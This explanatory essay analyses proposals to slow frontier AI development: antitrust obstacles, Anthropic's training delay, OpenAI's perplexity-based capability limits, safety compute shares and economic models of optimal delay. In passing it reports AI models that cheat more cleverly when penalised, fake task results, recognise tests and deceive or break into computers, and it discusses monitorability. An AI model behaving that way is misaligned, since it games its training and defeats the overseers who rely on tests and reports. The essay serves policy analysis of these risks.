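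Other chief executives responded within hours. The Indian Express quotes Sam Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the proposal the right direction, with details still to work out. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later qualified this, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker commitment, because it would give testers more time before a release but would not have prevented July's attack, which happened during testing.

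President Trump rejected the idea within days. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that only China would gain from a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both governments had grounds for suspicion, since the essay asked for China's cooperation while supporting export controls meant to preserve the American lead.

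David Sacks objected more simply that companies wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. This is partly right in the two-company example. Company A could be more cautious than it is, but above a safety level of 0.3 it would lose to B, and B's precautions would then determine the risk. A slowdown by one company helps if that company keeps its lead or if its rivals would be at least as careful in its place.

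The administration's position softened somewhat by the end of the month. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. The accord does not limit the pace of development.

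### Antitrust law

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a race could agree to be more cautious. In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures only partial protection, according to the firm. Two companies would probably face less legal risk if they wrote a stop-signal test together than if they agreed not to release an agent before a set date.

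Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Soon afterwards, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will need more than similar statements, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement. Even a weak case may make a company's lawyers wary of meetings about the pace of development.

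Altman held that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. This is true of testing, monitoring and pauses that a company decides on alone, but not of a company's promise to wait if a rival promises the same. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared test methods, but it would reassure companies less if they wanted to agree on release dates, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

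Critics see the antitrust problem as a reason to drop the idea. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other incumbents from newcomers. The race model strengthens this objection because its recommendations include merging teams to reduce their number, which competition law exists to prevent. Fewer companies might test more carefully, but customers would pay more and a few executives would hold more power. A law that sets the same testing requirement for every frontier developer would avoid some of these problems, since it need not divide the market or fix any company's position in it.

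### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and strengthen alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

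Unlike OpenAI's August pause, this delay didn't need an accident to trigger it. How much it weakens Anthropic's competitive position depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. By these estimates, domestic competition limits the length of a voluntary delay more than competition with China does, although politicians talk mostly about China. Delays also forgo more progress than they used to. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR found, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

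Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. If testers could use all of it, 10,000 copies of the coding agent could complete about 6.7 million half-hour trials, more than twice the number needed for the stop-signal target. But there would be little time to fix a failure and start again, and not enough for an investigation like METR's 11-week study of the company's research. A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it ends on the same day even if the tests are inconclusive.

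### Limits tied to proof of monitoring

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day as Amodei's announcement, would make the wait depend on evidence. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. This focus does not favor OpenAI, whose own Astra has a less revealing chain of thought than its predecessor.

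Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Under their proposal, other laboratories would share that disadvantage. The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not set a first limit or a date.

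To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, or fragment of text, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

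log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*.

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower values are better. If the correct tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, meaning that the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's scores on a sample of its own code. The third column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms:

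| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in ability, and nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki expects models scoring between 0.68 and 0.70 to have new abilities, be harder to audit and be better at recognising tests. The proposal is to agree on a limit that developers won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. This limit could take effect while a model is still in training, unlike a checkpoint based on demonstrated hacking ability.

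Perplexity also has an advantage over a cap on computing power. Developers can get around the cap by finding more efficient methods, but any such method that produces a better predictor still lowers perplexity.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models give the same total probability to a passage, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the models score 0.80 and 1.00 per token, though they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

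The choice of text is harder to settle. A model predicts text better if it has trained on similar text, so OpenAI's code would probably favour OpenAI's models. The code is also private, so outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores. A neutral body could test every company's models on its own collection of text, but it would have to keep the collection secret, and any choice of code, prose or mathematics would favour some companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other laboratories.

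Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress in that period came from later training and from letting models reason before they answer, neither of which improves the score. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress. If companies agreed on such a limit now, they would have a strong incentive to focus on the kinds of training it doesn't measure. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal therefore matter at least as much as perplexity.

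The race model suggests that publishing capability scores could also make the race worse if no agreement follows. Pachocki acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in the model, knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk. However, Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. OpenAI says it lacks information about its rivals' safety standards. The model doesn't cover this kind of information, but sharing it would be less likely to lead anyone to neglect safety.

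### What one company can do alone

A company does not need a competitor's agreement to admit evaluators, pay for monitoring, delay its own training or hold back a model that fails its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done most of these things. A shared limit on capability would require competitors to agree, and the two-company example shows why their compliance would need to be checked.

If enmity is 0.5 and there is no agreement, A wins with safety of 0.6, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. If both promised full precautions and kept to them, A would still win, but the outcome would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, so both would gain. But if A keeps the promise, B can break it, set its safety just below 0.7 and win, which is worth almost 0.7 to B. A therefore has no reason to rely on B's promise unless somebody can see what precautions B is taking.

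Evaluators inside each company could do that, at least for American developers. Mowshowitz doubts that they have all the access the companies promised, because even a well-meaning laboratory has trade secrets to protect. They would need enough access to see a company's test results and to confirm that the tests were finished and no undisclosed training run was under way.

Checking China's compliance would be much harder. Amodei's proposal for coordination has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The New Indian Express compares this with arms control. Satellites could count the missiles that the SALT agreements capped, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. One idea is to sell AI chips with an attached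 system that monitors their use, but this would take years to spread and would give countries a reason to hide chips.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries couldn't reliably detect underground tests. AI developers could likewise start with promises that an evaluator can verify. A promise to run a set number of stop-signal trials before releasing an agent, on tasks the evaluator chooses, would be easier to check than a limit on the speed of research.

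## How much effort and delay safety research deserves

An evaluator inside a company can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, but someone still has to decide how much testing to promise. A developer that does safety research in parallel with development also has to choose what share of its people, money and computing power to spend on safety, and how long to hold a system back while that work continues. The right length of delay depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

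### What companies spend on safety now

The best recent figures are for computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements of AI development, including how a company divides its computing power, and gave Anthropic's own numbers. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so these figures probably understate the share that went to safety.

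OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI has not said how much computing it devotes to safety in total. Its new monitoring also uses extra computing power, but that monitoring protects against agents already running and is not research into making later ones safer.

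Figures for papers, staff and money are older or less complete. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022. Companies seldom break down their staff or budgets by purpose. Anthropic, for example, moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects but gave no total for comparison.

These shares are easy to misread because they are fractions of different totals. If a company uses 70% of its computing power for research and the rest for customers, 6% of the research portion is only about 4% of the total. Computing power is also a poor measure of some work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A researcher who spends a month working out what the stop rule should require uses almost no computing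 power, unlike one who runs three million trials of it.

### Targets and what they would buy

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If Anthropic's 6% were a fair measure of safety's share of its research budget, the company would have to spend more than five times as much on safety to reach that target.

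In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over four years. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman later explained safety researchers' departures by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit traditional AI safety work.

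Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have covered a smaller share of the company's computing power each year, because it applied only to what the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the initial total is only 1.25% of the total four years later. A target set as a share of current spending avoids this problem.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled the effect of giving safety research a larger share of a company's computing power. In the model, the company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Progress from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in that period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic scenario and from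 25% to 14% in a milder one. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise get during the period.

These results depend on the model's assumption about how productive safety research is, so they don't show that a real company would get the same return. The model is more useful for comparing where the computing power for safety research could come from. Taking it from customers doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, but halving that research's share of computing power slows it by only 29%, because its speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capability.

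### Safety work that adds capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that rewards answers human raters prefer, shows how that can happen. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique at OpenAI while trying to make models act as people intend. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits it with enabling the public release of chatbots and giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Christiano thinks RLHF will probably break down at some point as models become more capable.

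The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Training it to report a broken task instead of faking a result makes it safer, but also makes it a better product that customers will trust with more. Proving that the permission gate works doesn't improve the model's abilities, but it may also lead customers to give the agent more access.

Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, is one way to choose between projects. It means weighing a project's effect on safety against its effect on capability. Suppose ordinary safety research cuts the risk by 40% a year, and a new technique would cut it by a further 10% but bring dangerous models forward by two months. The two months of lost research would have cut the risk by about 8%, so the technique barely helps. If it brought the models forward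 by three months, it would increase the risk.

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, has a more radical objection. He supports a pause in AI development but also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, as he told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. He mainly worries that a few companies will wield extremely powerful AI, and a system that reliably obeys its creators could make this worse. His objection applies less to the ability to stop a system, since a regulator needs that ability too. Casper doesn't oppose safety research in general. He was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of safety research priorities.

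### A simple model of delay

How long a developer should wait can be worked out in an illustrative model. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases a system today. Safety research reduces this risk at a rate *k*, so after *t* years the risk is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). Delay also reduces the benefits at a rate of *d* a year. If a catastrophe destroys all the benefits, the expected value of releasing the system after *t* years is

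(1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)) × e^(−*dt*).

Waiting slightly longer gains value in proportion to *kp*, because the risk falls, and loses value in proportion to *d*(1 − *p*), because the benefits come later. The gain equals the loss when *p* = *d*/(*k* + *d*). The developer should wait while the risk is above this level and then release the system.

Suppose *p*₀ is 20%, *k* is 0.5 and *d* is 2%. The best time to release is after about 3.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.8%. If each year of delay reduces the benefits by 10% instead, the developer should wait only about four months and accept a risk of 16.7%.

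The next table keeps *p*₀ at 20% and *d* at 2% and varies only the speed of safety progress:

| *k* | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the best release date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 20% | None |
| 0.1 | 10% | 16.7% | 1.8 years |
| 0.25 | 22% | 7.4% | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 3.8% | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.0% | 1.5 years |

Delay should be longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow research achieves too little to make waiting worthwhile and very fast research doesn't need a long delay. With these values of *p*₀ and *d*, no rate of progress justifies waiting much more than four years.

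The model assumes that the worst outcome is losing the benefits, which is wrong when a failure harms other people. Suppose a new version of the coding agent has a 20% chance of a fault that would destroy customers' records. Testing halves that chance every month, and each month of delay costs 5% of the agent's value. By the formula, the company should release it after about a month and a half, with a 6.7% chance of the fault. But if the lost records would also cost customers nine times what the agent is worth, the acceptable chance is a tenth as large, and the company should wait nearly five months. A company that doesn't have to pay for these losses will release the agent too early.

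### What Jones, Binder and Bostrom found

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a model of the same form, in which the danger of delay is that something else wipes out humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and research cuts AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to release a superintelligent system is when its risk has fallen to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction will accept a risk of 9%, by the same formula. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, because it could lower the risk enough for such a government to release a system while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

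In 2024, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026) summarises the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Suppose life at present is worth 6 units and doubling everyone's income adds 0.7. People should then accept up to a 10% risk of extinction for the first doubling. For the fifth, they should accept up to 7% if every doubling adds another 0.7, but only 0.6% if each adds half as much as the one before. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. His basic model can't show how much a delay for safety research would be worth, because it assumes that research doesn't reduce the risk.

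Bostrom's paper does include safety progress, and considers only the interests of people alive today. It first compares releasing superintelligence now with never releasing it. If people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it, release increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is this high because the comparison rules out delay. When Bostrom allows delay, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years if the initial risk is substantial, and both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier release, as in the table above.

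In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Whose interests count makes a large difference. People with an average of 40 years left have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is close to the 2% loss from each year of delay in the first example. Someone who also counts all future generations might use Binder's 0.1% instead, and with *p*₀ at 20% and *k* at 0.5 would wait about nine years for the risk to fall to 0.2%. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that a full answer would have to consider this perspective.

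### How fast safety research reduces the risk

People who agree about whose interests count can still disagree about delay because they expect different rates of progress. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability "could greatly reduce the risk". If *k* is 0.5, two years would reduce a 20% risk to 7.4%, which fits that description. If *k* is 0.1, the risk would still be 16.4%.

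Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much less optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Reducing the risk from 20% to 1% takes six years if *k* is 0.5 and 30 years if it is 0.1. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, Lifland wants American companies to proceed as slowly as they can without losing to China.

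Lifland's group also modelled how much time the measures Amodei favours would gain. The last column of this table applies the formula with *k* at 0.5, starting from a 20% risk:

| Measure | Delay before dangerous capabilities arrive | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 19.9% |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 4 weeks | 19.2% |
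| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 16% to 17% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 7% to 12% |

The six-week delay gains so little time because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Waiting periods gain more because they stop a company from using each new AI model to build the next. The delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but even on Amodei's own view of safety progress, Anthropic's voluntary steps so far have gained much less time than he thinks is needed.

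Nobody has a good way to measure *k*. If the risk of catastrophe halved with every new model, a short delay would be enough. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as its predecessor in replays of coding work, but the risk may not have fallen as much, because Astra may have recognised some of the tests and a more capable model can do more damage with each failure. The mathematical model also assumes that capability stays the same while researchers work. If capability advances, the risk can rise even as safety methods improve.

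### Slowing now or building stronger models first

Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, published by Christiano and Wiblin, that developers should probably slow down now. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if they built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that this is a subjective judgement. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

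He argues, in part, that safety progress is uncertain. Training rewards models for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. With a 50% initial risk and a 2% loss from delay, the formula gives a recommended wait of about five years if *k* is 0.5 and eleven if it is 0.1.

He also argues that developers are not yet equipped to stop later, when stopping will matter most. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, somebody might steal it, and the company might not notice from its own risk assessments that things were going wrong. He therefore wants security, governance and risk management in place before developers reach that point. This is a good reason to slow down even for someone optimistic about alignment, because a delay is of little use if someone can end it by stealing the model.

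The opposing view is that useful safety research needs the strongest models. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it thought its models were unsafe, although it will keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that staying at the frontier lets the company do empirical safety research and gives it more credibility when it calls for regulation.

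In the delay model, *k* therefore depends on which AI systems researchers can study. Suppose research on present systems cuts the risk from a future system by 10% a year, while research on that future system itself would cut it by 60% a year. Waiting two years before building the system would reduce a 20% risk to 16.2%, while building it first and then waiting two years before using it would reduce the risk to 3.2%. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom similarly recommends moving quickly to the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

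This plan works only if the company can keep the system safe for two years. A pause before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The argument for waiting for stronger models is also weaker than it was. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers have plenty to study without building stronger ones. On balance, that favours slowing now, though it doesn't show that studying current models will be enough.

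### Letting AI do the safety research

Safety research could also go much faster if AI did most of it. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

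Each of these failures came with a score, so the agents could try many methods and keep whatever worked. Choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, and humans an estimated 77%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 such tests, so even the best model's score was hard to distinguish from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. This suggests that judgement about safety research doesn't automatically improve with general ability.

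Suppose safety researchers spend 70% of their time running experiments and 30% deciding which to run. If AI agents run the experiments ten times as fast and people still make the decisions, the work takes 37% as long, so research is about 2.7 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, research would be only about 3.3 times as fast. Capability research may benefit more, because it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. In that case, automation would speed up safety research but still leave it further behind capability research.

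Companies already use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may struggle to verify such oversight, and lists methods for verifying it among the priorities for research. It also points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, more research would not have helped unless companies also applied existing findings.

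### The costs of delay

Superintelligence might save many lives, so delaying it could mean more deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Amodei makes the same point with the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How many more people would die depends on how much sooner cures would arrive without the delay, and on whether clinical trials, factories or hospitals would slow their use anyway.

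People can also keep using present models while stronger ones are delayed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that people have barely begun to benefit from the AI they already have. If doctors and scientists could spend a two-year pause finding uses for present models, the benefits lost would be smaller than a comparison between stronger AI and no AI suggests.

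Delay also prolongs other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that aligned superintelligence could reduce risks from synthetic biology and other technologies. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. Slower progress also prolongs the use of models that are already dangerous. In Gan's model, part of the risk accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use, so slower development increases that part unless safety research reduces it faster.

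Rivals limit how long one country can wait. Amodei puts American developers' lead over China at 6 to 12 months. If they used all of it for safety research and *k* were 0.5, a 20% risk would fall to between 12% and 16%. A longer delay would need China's agreement or some way to slow its progress. Mowshowitz thinks people worry too much about rivals overtaking a paused American laboratory, and agrees with Christiano that theft of a model could matter more. A thief gains the lead without doing the research, so protecting model weights also makes a longer delay possible.

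A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in model size, a problem known as hardware overhang. If companies keep installing chips while nobody may train larger models, they will be able to train much larger ones as soon as the pause ends. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a company would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause and could skip several generations of models in which researchers might have noticed new failures.

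A pause might reduce the demand for chips, which would make the jump smaller. Regulators could also lift the limit gradually. If they let companies double the computing power of their largest training runs every three months, while total computing power kept doubling every six, companies would need two years to catch up. Evaluators could test a model after each of the eight doublings before allowing the next.
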